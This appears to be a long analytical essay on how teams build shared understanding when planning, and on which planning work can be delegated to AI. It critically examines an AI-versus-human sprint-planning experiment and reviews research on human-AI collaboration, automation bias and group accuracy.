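Teams may be able to build shared understanding with less effort than discussion takes. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, tested two possible ways: briefings from leaders and training in working together. They put undergraduates into 79 three-person tank platoons in a simple simulation, then varied the briefings, the training, and whether the environment was routine or new.

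Marks and colleagues found that both the briefings and the training affected the members' mental models, and that the models in turn improved communication and performance. So people do not have to work everything out together, because a leader can create some shared understanding by telling them things.

The experiment did not vary how much the teams discussed, so it doesn't show what a discussion would have added to a briefing. It would probably have added knowledge that the leader didn't have. The bookshop's product owner could have explained the sprint clearly, and two developers would still have left with different ideas of a failed payment, because she didn't know there was a question about it. If somebody had interrupted her to ask, the briefing would have become a discussion.

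Clark and Brennan point out that the writer of an email or letter can revise it before sending, and the recipient can reread it, whereas speech fades quickly. But the writer can't see whether the reader looks puzzled, and the reader has to work out the context alone. Correcting a misunderstanding takes another message, which no one will send unless the reader notices the misunderstanding.

Applied to the bookshop team, the comparison looks like this:

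| | Planning discussion | Leader's briefing | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on what the leader already knows | Works, but takes everyone's time | Works well | Works well, and people can look it up later |
| Finding assumptions that nobody has stated | Works if somebody asks the right question | Needs a listener to interrupt | Depends on a reader spotting a problem and writing back |
| Learning who knows what | People hear who can answer | People learn mostly about the leader | Works if the writer names the right person |
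| Checking that others have understood | Replies give good evidence | Nods and questions give some | The writer learns little until people act |

A new colleague who joins in the second week would probably learn the reserved-book rule faster from the document than from six people's memories of the meeting. The discussion is more useful earlier, while the team is still working out what the document should contain.

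### What discussion costs and what it misses

A two-hour meeting of six people takes twelve working hours, or a day and a half of one person's time. That time is well spent if the meeting prevents two days of incompatible code, but not if everybody already agreed, and the team cannot know beforehand which will be the case.

Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it in the meeting. If all six team members know that the client cares most about cards, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If only one of them has read that refunds need a signed contract, the chance is just 30%, even though the other five don't know it.

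In a 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups choosing among fictional candidates for student president often missed the best one when the facts in that candidate's favour were scattered among the members. Transactive memory should help, since people who know which colleague is likely to have a fact can ask for it.

Discussion can also spread a mistake. If a confident colleague persuades the team that the provider handles refunds automatically, each member has heard several others agree and has less reason to check. In the studies that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined, team performance had a correlation of .34 with the accuracy of members' mental models and .30 with their similarity, so there is no sign that agreement matters more than accuracy. Some of the benefit of planning together may come from each person understanding the task better, which careful reading might also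 achieve.

### When the loss should be largest

A team can miss out on deliberation when a manager, a consultant or software supplies the plan. On this account, the resulting loss of shared understanding would depend on the work in each case.

The harm from a misunderstanding should be larger when people depend on each other. If six people each translate a different page of the bookshop's website, one who misreads the instructions spoils one page, whereas a developer who misreads "refused" can spoil the work of three others. The evidence is mixed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared models had a stronger link to teamwork behaviour in highly interdependent teams than in moderately interdependent ones (.34 against .21), but a weaker link to performance (.28 against .38). The studies they analysed included no teams with low interdependence, so the meta-analysis can't show whether separable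 work suffers less.

The loss should also be larger when circumstances change. A plan covers what to do if things go as expected, and people who know the reasons behind it can use them to decide what to do when things don't. In the tank experiment, mental models predicted performance more strongly in new environments than in routine ones. This is fairly good evidence because the researchers chose which environments the teams faced. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* reports that groups were more likely to grasp the general principles of a type of task if they already had a transactive memory and had done two such tasks.

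In the meta-analysis, shared models correlated less strongly with performance in action teams, such as sports teams and military combat teams (.25), than in teams that mainly make decisions (.40) or in project teams (.52), which include product developers like the bookshop's six. These results don't support a related expectation among theorists, described by Lim and Klein (2006), that shared models help most when work is urgent and there is little chance to talk.

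The loss should also be larger when important knowledge is unwritten. Anyone can read the client's wishes if they are all in the email, but if the product owner remembers that the client complained last year about lost reservations, someone has to get her to mention it. None of these studies tested this prediction, and groups tend to dwell on what their members already know in common, so the complaint might not come up in a meeting either.

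An experiment could test the first two predictions with pairs of teams. In each pair, one team discusses a task and writes a plan, and the other studies that plan for the same amount of time. Both then carry it out. Some pairs do separable work and others interdependent work, and half the pairs of each kind run into a problem midway that the plan does not cover. The teams that only read the plan should do about as well as their partners on separable work that goes as expected, but clearly worse on interdependent work that goes wrong. If they do just as well in the second case, the discussion added nothing beyond the written plan.

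## Where might the line between harmless and harmful delegation lie?

Caraeni and colleagues proposed their offloading threshold in April 2026, based on an experiment at Vierra Digital, a web agency with 35 to 50 staff.

### Three teams build the same page

The agency formed three six-person Scrum teams, whose members averaged 3.2 years of Scrum experience. No one served on more than one team. Each team built the same landing page, with animations and live connections to other systems, from the same client requirements and technical specification. The job totaled 47 story points over three two-week sprints.

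They planned it in three different ways:

- In the AI-only team, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, did all of the planning, including the list of risks. The six people carried out the plan and took no part in planning decisions.
- The people-only team used no AI. Its members estimated the tasks together and held a separate discussion of risks.
- For the hybrid team, Claude drafted a backlog, a velocity forecast and a basic list of risks before each planning meeting. The team then checked the estimates and held a compulsory session to write down its assumptions and look for risks the AI had missed.

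When each team was 40% of the way through its second sprint, the client asked for a change. The page was going to use another company's library of ready-made animation code, but the client had become worried about the licence and wanted the team to build a replacement. This meant reassessing the design, moving story points around and redoing some of the connections between parts.

| | AI only | People only | Hybrid |
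|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.50 hours | 1.80 hours |
| Total completion time | 78.5 hours | 91.0 hours | 82.0 hours |
| Forecast error | 8.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Risks listed in advance | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Rework rate | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Recovery from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |

The risk capture rate compares the risks a team listed in advance with all the risks that came up. Rework is time spent redoing work the team had marked as finished.

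The AI-only team planned in 23 minutes and finished first. The hybrid team did best on everything else in the table. The client, who did not know which team had built which page, preferred the hybrid team's page.

Most of the AI-only team's rework came from one conflict. The client had specified a component library, a set of ready-made buttons, menus and forms. The AI chose an incompatible CSS framework, which controls how a page looks. The team discovered the conflict 60% of the way through fitting the parts together and spent 7.2 hours on repairs. The people-only team had listed the conflict as a risk and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it. The hybrid team had also caught it during planning.

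### The offloading threshold and the four-way grid

Caraeni and colleagues explain these results with the offloading threshold. In their account, a team can safely delegate a forecast or the formatting of a backlog, because this frees attention for harder questions. Delegation becomes harmful when it includes work that requires unwritten knowledge of the organisation, judgment about unfamiliar technical dependencies, or a sense of what the client wants but has not said. The team then receives a finished plan without having done the thinking that would have shown it where the project was vulnerable.

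To help teams apply the idea, they sort planning tasks by two properties. Computational complexity is the degree to which a task relies on calculation and large amounts of past data. Contextual ambiguity is the degree to which it relies on unwritten knowledge, new dependencies or unstated preferences. Each combination has its own rule:

| | Low contextual ambiguity | High contextual ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
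| **High computational complexity** | Forecasting velocity: the AI makes the forecast, and a person confirms that it suits the current sprint | Working out the effects of a change in scope: people explain the situation, the AI models the numbers, and they go back and forth |
| **Low computational complexity** | Writing status reports: the AI does all of it | Identifying risks: people lead, and use the AI's list as material to question |

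They consider the bottom right cell the most important. Thinking of what could go wrong with the bookshop's refunds takes hardly any calculation, but it requires knowing about the unsigned contract. For tasks like this, the team should treat the AI's output as a starting point and must write down risks that the AI did not identify.

The grid is easy to use when people can see that a task is ambiguous. But at the bookshop, nobody thought "failed payment" was ambiguous until the tester asked about it. If the team had sorted its tasks beforehand, it might well have put that task in the left-hand column and let the AI write it.

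The experiment also didn't test the grid, which would require teams that delegate different cells, such as one that hands over only its forecasts and another that hands over only its risk list. Caraeni and colleagues compared delegating everything, delegating nothing, and a mixture in which the AI drafted even the first list of risks. They conclude from the experiment that the threshold lies at identifying risks, stating assumptions and planning for contingencies. But the AI-only team delegated all of its planning at once, so its problems can't be traced to any one of these tasks.

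### How much one team per method can show

With only one team for each method, any other difference between the teams could have produced the results. Such differences can be large. For *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009) hired four companies in Norway to build the same web-based system independently from the same specification. Each team had two developers and a project manager, with similar qualifications. The finished systems had defect scores from 10 to 31, with severe defects counting for more. The client's staff spent between 85 and 155 hours on each project.

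Anda and colleagues deliberately picked companies whose bids differed widely in price, so three teams inside one agency would probably vary less. Still, the AI-only team had 11.1 hours of rework and the hybrid team had 7.1, a smaller ratio than either of those differences. Without the framework conflict, the AI-only team would have had 3.9 hours, the least of the three. It would be unfair to leave the conflict out, because it is just the kind of failure the theory predicts, but one lucky guess about a framework would have reversed the ranking.

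The hybrid team had another advantage. Caraeni and colleagues designed its protocol after analysing how the other two teams had done on the same project, and they aimed it at the AI-only team's main weakness. In an agency of that size, members of the hybrid team could also have heard about the project from colleagues. There is no evidence that they did, but using a new project would have ruled it out.

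The dates don't fit together either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives the model's release date as 17 February 2026 on its page *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. The AI-only team had to finish before the hybrid team could start, so two six-week sprints beginning that day would have ended on 12 May, but the paper came out in April. Perhaps the sprints were shorter than planned, since 80 hours of work does not fill six weeks for six people, or perhaps one team used a different model. Caraeni and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

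The hybrid team's lead over the people-only team may owe more to its instructions than to the AI. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code that contained two security flaws. Reviewers told to look for security problems were eight times as likely to find them as reviewers with no special instructions. Giving them a checklist as well made no significant difference, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code. The people-only team at Vierra discussed risks, but nobody required it to run the same structured search as the hybrid team. If someone had, it might have found 13 risks too.

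Caraeni and colleagues call the hybrid team's result "superadditive" because it found 13 risks, more than the AI's 4 or the people-only team's 11. The word usually means more than the sum, which here is 15. Merging the other two lists would have given between 11 and 15 risks, depending on how much they overlapped. The best evidence that the combination added something is that the hybrid team found old, undocumented style rules in the client's template, a risk that was on neither of the other lists. By the researchers' estimate, this discovery saved five to seven hours of rework.

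A longer list of risks does not always mean a better plan. In three of the experiments in Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, 151 software developers estimated how much work a small system would take. Before estimating, some listed only the most important risks, while others searched for more. In all three experiments, the developers who searched for more gave lower estimates. In one, their median estimate was 200 hours, compared with 316 for the others. Companies that had built essentially the same system had needed about 700 hours.

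Any one of these differences could have been due to chance. Jørgensen suggests that the last risks people think of tend to be minor, which makes the whole project feel safer. The hybrid team seems to have avoided this problem, since its forecast was the most accurate of the three.

### Numbers that do not add up

Caraeni and colleagues tested some of the differences statistically by comparing the teams sprint by sprint, which gave them three pairs of figures per test. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the planning method had no effect. Their p-values are one-sided, meaning that they count only differences in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided values are about twice as large:

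| Comparison | Published p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capture, AI only and hybrid | .007 | .014 |
| Risk capture, AI only and people only | .013 | .026 |
| Rework, AI only and hybrid | .027 | .054 |

The difference in rework therefore just misses the customary .05 threshold. It also appears much weaker when calculated from the published rates for each sprint. The AI-only team's rate was higher than the hybrid team's by 0.3, 9.2 and 3.2 percentage points, an average of 4.2 with a standard error of 2.6. This gives a test statistic of about 1.6 and a two-sided p-value of about .25, whereas Caraeni and colleagues report a test statistic of 4.12.

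Even a correct test would have the same basic weakness. Three sprints by one team are not independent trials of a planning method, because the same people and early decisions affect all three.

The breakdown of risks by category has a different problem:

| Risks captured | AI only | People only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dependencies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Client behaviour | 33% | 100% | 100% |
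| Third-party services | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| New or specific to this project | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Overall | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |

The hybrid team captured 100% of the risks in every category but only 13 of 15 (86.7%) overall, so the two risks it missed do not appear in any category.

The AI-only column is also inconsistent. Its overall rate of 36.4% is 4 out of 11. The category with a 20% rate must contain at least five risks, and those with rates of 33% and 67% at least three each, which accounts for all 11 risks and all 4 that the AI captured (1 + 1 + 2). Unless some risks belong to two categories, the last category contains no risks, and its 0% is zero out of zero.

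This matters because Caraeni and colleagues treat that 0% as their most important result. They also write that all seven risks the AI-only team missed were specific to the client's technical environment. The AI may well have been bad at finding such risks, but we can't tell from their table how bad. The people-only column does add up, with 5, 3, 3 and 3 risks in the four categories and 11 out of 14 captured.

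The totals of 11, 14 and 15 show that each team was scored against a different list of risks, although the project was the same. A team that spots an unusual risk can lengthen its own list, but a team that misses it isn't marked down. Scoring every team against the same list would change the percentages but not the order of the teams, because the AI-only team listed the fewest risks and the hybrid team the most.

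### What the hybrid team's planning cost

Caraeni and colleagues calculate that the hybrid approach costs only 1.0% more than planning by AI alone ($4,272 versus $4,229). Both totals cover planning, execution and rework, with every hour charged at $47.

But the execution cost is the total completion time multiplied by $47, and completion time seems to include rework already. The AI-only team's 11.1 hours of rework are 14.1% of its 78.5 total hours, almost exactly its published rework rate, and the other two teams' figures match too. If completion time does include rework, adding rework again counts it twice and makes the AI-only team look more expensive than it was.

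The planning cost is also unclear. In this calculation, the hybrid team's 1.80 hours cost $84.60, which covers one person's time. If all six attended meetings that lasted 1.80 hours, their time cost $507.60.

| | AI only | Hybrid | Extra cost of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $4,229 | $4,272 | 1% |
| Rework counted once | $3,707 | $3,939 | 6% |
| Rework counted once, six people in the meetings | $3,707 | $4,362 | 18% |

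Six percent is the best estimate if the planning figure already covers everybody's time. The experiment's cost per story point does not provide a separate check, because the project had 47 points and an hour cost $47, so the cost per point in dollars always equals the number of hours. The AI-only team's wins on completion time and cost per point are therefore the same result.

### A weaker plan or a missing discussion?

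The most serious problem is that either of two things could have caused the AI-only team's difficulties. Its plan listed only four risks, and it had no planning discussion. This problem would remain even if every figure were right.

The AI-only team lost 7.2 hours because its plan did not mention the framework conflict. The people-only team's plan mentioned it and set aside time for a check. A developer who had missed every meeting could have read that line and run the check, so the incident can be explained without reference to shared understanding.

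Caraeni and colleagues did not measure shared mental models. They could have asked each member separately which tasks depended on which and who knew about what, and compared the answers. Their closest substitute is recovery time, since people who understand the reasons for a plan should find the plan easier to change. But the AI-only team handled the client's change in the same sprint as the framework conflict, so its 6.5-hour recovery time may partly reflect existing problems in the code.

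Separating the two causes requires teams that the experiment did not have:

| | The team discussed the plan | The team only received the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan lists most of the risks** | People only, hybrid | Nobody |
| **Plan lists few of the risks** | Nobody | AI only |

The missing control is a group of teams given a good plan, such as the hybrid team's, that they did not make. If several such teams recovered from the client's change in about three hours, the quality of the plan would explain most of the original difference, and a good enough AI plan would be sufficient. If they took six hours, the lack of discussion would be the more likely cause.

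Older research suggests that these teams would do somewhat worse than the ones that made the plan. *Some Experiments in Planning and Operating* (1963) reports three experiments in which people performed better with plans they had developed themselves than with other people's plans. They also had better attitudes, so they may have tried harder as well as understood more.

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the quality of a plan from who wrote it, though it studied individuals and their personal goals. The 470 participants first reflected on the past year. Some then wrote three goals for themselves, while the others received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The AI's goals scored far higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific and measurable. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written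 their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

People with AI-written goals felt less ownership of them, and in the analysis by Chi and colleagues this accounted for part of the difference in action. A better text can therefore achieve less when the person who has to act on it did not write it. Developers can't ignore a sprint plan as easily as a personal goal, because carrying it out is their job. But members of the AI-only team may still have cared less about a plan they had no part in, which is a third possible explanation for the team's results.

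### Did the AI lack judgment or information?

Caraeni and colleagues say that the AI missed risks because they were not in its training data, but their own examples make this doubtful. An expired access token, an unavailable font and a layout that breaks on phones are all familiar problems in web development. However, the training data could not have included the fact that this client's token was about to expire.

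They do not report the instructions they gave the AI or the files they let it see. That leaves at least three possible explanations:

- **The AI did not have the information.** It could not have found the old style rules in the client's template without seeing the template.
- **It did not ask.** A planner who doesn't know how the client's systems handle access tokens can ask somebody who does.
- **It had the information and did not use it.** The client had specified the component library. If the AI had the specification, it could have checked whether its own choice of framework would work.

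The agency could have supplied the missing information fairly easily. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the model could take in an entire codebase in a single request, using a feature that was still being tested. In principle, the agency could have given it the client's template along with the requirements.

The other two failures do occur. *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025) studied people who used ChatGPT to plan long-term personal tasks. Participants liked how ChatGPT turned vague aims into concrete steps, but often found the plans generic. One complained of never being asked how many people were involved, although the answer would have changed the plan completely. Others found that plans didn't account for constraints they had described in detail. These are users' impressions of earlier AI systems, but they show that access to information may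 not be enough.

Studies that gave AI and people the same information have produced mixed results. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models acted as security experts and estimated how likely people were to succeed in developing malware with an AI's help. Two panels of human experts had already made estimates for the same five tasks. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 percentage points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the same panel's by 12.8 points and were generally higher, but they ranked the tasks in the same order.

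*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. Five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the risks in a set of cybersecurity scenarios an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did. The experts weren't necessarily right, so this doesn't prove that the models judged badly. In both studies, somebody had already described the risks, whereas a team planning a sprint has to notice risks that nobody has described.

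An agency could find out which explanation is right without building anything. It could have an AI plan a finished project three times and list the risks each time, first from the client's requirements alone, then with the client's code as well, and finally with the chance to question the product owner. The agency could then compare each list with the problems that came up in the project. If the AI found 4 of 15 risks from the requirements and 12 once it had the code, the main problem was lack of information. If it found only 4 each time, the problem was the model itself.

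How long the proposed line stays where it is depends partly on why the AI-only plan was weak. If the AI lacked information, a team could improve the plan now by giving it more access. If the AI failed to ask questions or use the information it had, a newer model might do better. Caraeni and colleagues expect the boundaries in their grid to move as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fourth among the models that Epoch AI tracked when it came out, and it has since fallen to a tie for 55th.

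However, a better AI plan would not replace the discussion the team missed. The offloading threshold combines two boundaries that may lie in different places. One depends on how well an AI can do a task, and it moves as models and their access to information improve. The other depends on whether doing the task teaches team members something they will need later, which a better model does not change. In the Vierra experiment, the AI identified risks badly, so delegating that task crossed the first boundary. Whether it also crossed the second is unknown. An AI that listed all 15 risks would make that easier to test, because the team would have a good plan that none of its members had discussed.

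## What do studies of human-AI decisions say about which work to delegate?

Engineers and psychologists were asking which work to give to machines long before Caraeni and colleagues proposed their offloading threshold. They have used three criteria: which step of the work the machine takes over, whether the person or the machine is better at the task, and whether the person still forms their own view.

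### Gathering, analysing, choosing and acting

Research on automation in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals often divides a job into four stages. In a hospital they might look like this:

1. **Gathering information.** A monitor alerts the nurse to an abnormal symptom.
2. **Analysing it.** Software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
3. **Choosing.** The software recommends a treatment.
4. **Acting.** A pump delivers the drug.

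Designers can automate each stage to different degrees. At the third stage, for example, software could offer several treatments, pick one unless the doctor objects, or decide without asking. At the bookshop, an AI system works at the first stage when it collects the client's emails, at the second when it points out that two emails conflict, at the third when it puts the tasks in order, and at the fourth when it writes the code.

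A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and industrial fault-finding. It measured the relationship between automation and results with rank correlations, which range from +1 (results improve with every increase in automation) to −1 (results worsen with every increase).

| | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
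|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −.29 | 11 |

More automation was associated with better results while the automation worked, but worse results when it failed and people suddenly had to do the job themselves. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +.68 while the automation worked and −.90 after it failed. One explanation is that people keep better track of the situation when they choose their own actions.

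This rule would suit the bookshop team, which could let AI gather and analyse information but make the choices itself. However, the −.90 seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure how people performed after a breakdown. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The meta-analysis also ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly, so it can't show how much worse people performed.

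Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work at all. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

Generative AI also makes the stages harder to separate. A chatbot summarising the bookshop's emails might leave out the one about vouchers because it looks minor. It would then have made a choice while apparently only gathering information, and the team can't reconsider that choice unless they know about it.

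### Whoever is better at the task

A simpler rule is to give each task to the person or the AI, whichever does it better, or to both if they do better together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for the conditions in which people and AI do better together. They combined 106 experiments that had results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before there was much research on generative AI.

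People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, so on the measures these experiments used, it would usually have been better to use only the person or only the AI, whichever performed better.

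| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the 370 results were for creating, and the gain they showed could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can fill in, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer.

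Relative skill made a larger difference. Cabrera and colleagues gave people the same kind of AI advice, right 73% of the time, on different tasks:

| | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell when advice about it is wrong. People who knew birds could take the AI's good answers and reject its bad ones. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so when they sometimes overruled the AI, they had no good basis for doing so.

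If this is right, a team should review AI output most actively in areas where its members know more than the AI does. The bookshop's product owner is well placed to correct an AI's description of what the client wants, but if she adjusts its velocity forecast, she might make it less accurate.

### How stronger AI changes the comparison

The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to search for new experiments, read them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes its results as of 26 October 2026, which cover 420 papers on generative AI. Hardly any of these were in the earlier analysis.

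People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall looks larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. It is also less certain than the gain, because only 54 experiments measured the AI alone.

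The AI was well ahead of people on decisions and about level with them on creative tasks. People gained most from AI help where the AI was stronger than they were. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, even compared with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways. Their AI agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each step.

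The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it probably contains few tests of the strongest current models. A simulation gives some idea of what happens as AI improves. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, used data from an experiment in which people and an AI sorted 100 pictures into ten classes. They compared three arrangements with a baseline of one unaided person per picture:

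| Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | AI alone | One person with AI advice | Pictures divided between AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Subgroup where the AI was weaker than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Subgroup where the AI was stronger than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

In the divided arrangement, the AI alone handled the 64 pictures on which its confidence was highest. One person with AI advice handled each of the next 16, and groups of about four people without AI handled the 20 hardest. Across all the data, this worked much better than having someone review every picture.

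When the AI was stronger than the people, however, dividing the pictures between people and AI was no more accurate than giving the AI all of them, and having one person review each picture lowered accuracy by about four points. If a future AI system is that much better than the bookshop team at identifying risks, the team will have to justify taking part by what its members learn rather than by accuracy.

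The division also depended on the AI being less confident about the pictures it was likely to get wrong. But an AI that has no information about the bookshop's unsigned contract may still be quite confident in its refund plan.

### People rarely got to learn when the AI was wrong

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the earlier meta-analysis makes collaboration look worse than it is. They reviewed its 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice. Only 10 of the papers gave participants feedback on which answers were right. A bookshop team that worked with the same AI for a year would get that feedback by seeing many of the AI's forecasts succeed or fail.

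Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both, they did 0.30 better, although the true effect could be zero. An explanation may just make an answer more persuasive until people have seen some explanations turn out to be wrong.

None of the experiments varied whether participants received feedback, so the difference may be due to something else about the experiments that provided it. Sprint planning also gives worse feedback than a laboratory experiment. A team may discover an overlooked risk weeks later or never, and it doesn't learn how another plan would have worked.

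### Whether the person still forms a view

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. Psychologists studied a form of it called automation bias before generative AI existed. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system did not alert them, as when nobody asks about refunds because the AI's list of risks omits them. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when a team builds a page based on the AI's false claim that the provider handles refunds automatically.

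Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a broader phenomenon they call cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts the AI's answer as their own without checking it. They use "offloading" more narrowly than usual, for cases where someone hands over part of a problem but keeps reasoning and fits the tool's output into their own thinking. Two people could therefore give an AI system the same task and get the same answer, with only one of them surrendering.

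Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small online sample. Everyone answered seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a problem of this type, a book and a bookmark might cost $11 together, with the book costing $10 more than the bookmark. Many people think the bookmark costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

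| Share of problems answered correctly | No AI | AI would give the right answer | AI would give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, participants with AI access consulted it on just over half the problems, and when they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without access, although about half the AI's answers were wrong. Getting more wrong answers from the AI did not make them noticeably less confident.

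In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Time pressure made people less accurate with or without AI, but it did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, while the others rejected 20%. Because the bonuses and feedback came together, it is unclear which of them helped.

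An 80% acceptance rate probably doesn't mean 80% surrender. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that someone accepts as surrender, and every wrong answer that someone corrects as offloading. On that definition, 73% of the cases across their experiments were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the problem wrong. But someone who works through the bookmark problem, gets $1 and then sees the AI agree has formed their own view, even if it's mistaken. People without AI got more than half the problems wrong, so this must have happened fairly often.

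The accuracy figures give a better idea of the harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all problems, including those where people did not ask for it. If the AI affected answers only when people consulted it, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 problems on which they consulted it, which is a large effect but much smaller than 80%.

The definition also misses cases that matter to a team. Shaw and Nave could not tell whether people who accepted a correct answer had understood it or just copied it. A team that copies a plan has formed no view of it, even if the plan is correct.

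### When checking makes things worse

The acceptance rates help explain why people add less as AI improves. Suppose an AI system is right on 900 of 1,000 problems, and people review its answers as they did in the first experiment. They would reject about 66 of the 900 right answers (7.3%) and 20 of the 100 wrong ones (20.2%). Even if they corrected all 20, they would have at least 46 fewer correct answers than the AI alone. At those rates, the review would leave the number of correct answers unchanged if the AI were right about 73% of the time.

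Bonuses and feedback raise the break-even point to at most about 84%. These figures are only illustrations, since people would probably treat an AI that was nearly always right differently from one that was wrong half the time. But they show that a reviewer who accepts too many wrong answers can still do more harm by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

Other evidence suggests that AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In a study by Capraro and colleagues, described in The Next Web article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, 44% of people without AI were willing to say they did not know, compared with 3% of those with it. Paying people raised the 3% only to 8%. The AI's advice was poor, and people who had it also gave far fewer correct answers.

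Admitting ignorance can be especially useful in a group. When nobody in the bookshop's planning meeting knew what should happen after a failed payment, the product owner said so and offered to ring the client. If an AI had given her a plausible answer, she might have passed it on.

### Five people with the same adviser

An AI can make a group less accurate even if it makes every member more accurate. Suppose five developers decide by majority vote whether a change to the payment page is safe to release. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time, because one person's mistake is usually outvoted.

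Now suppose all five receive advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time:

| | Each developer is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 84% |
| Each follows the AI 70% of the time | 77% | 81% |
| Everyone always follows the AI | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, each developer separately follows the AI on 70% of changes and decides alone on the rest. Each is a better judge than before, but when the AI is wrong, several of them tend to follow it at once, and the majority is right only 7% of the time. If they all always follow the AI, the majority decision is always the same as the AI's.

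Real colleagues' mistakes aren't fully independent, so a group without AI would gain less from voting than this example suggests. If the AI were right 95% of the time, following it would also easily beat the unaided vote.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found this pattern with real people. People who received AI advice became more accurate, but their answers grew more alike and they lost some of their unique human knowledge, meaning what a person knows that the AI does not. Groups simulated from the data were far less effective with AI advice than without it. Personalising the advice reduced the problem.

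The data came from the picture-sorting experiment. In it, 146 people worked alone and 160 saw an AI's suggestion for every picture. The AI was right on 77 of the 100. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta later fitted lines that relate accuracy to how certain the AI was, for groups of up to ten people. Their lines give these estimates:

| AI's certainty about a picture | One person: unaided / advised | Five people: unaided / advised | Ten people: unaided / advised |
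|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% / 54% | 74% / 54% | 81% / 53% |
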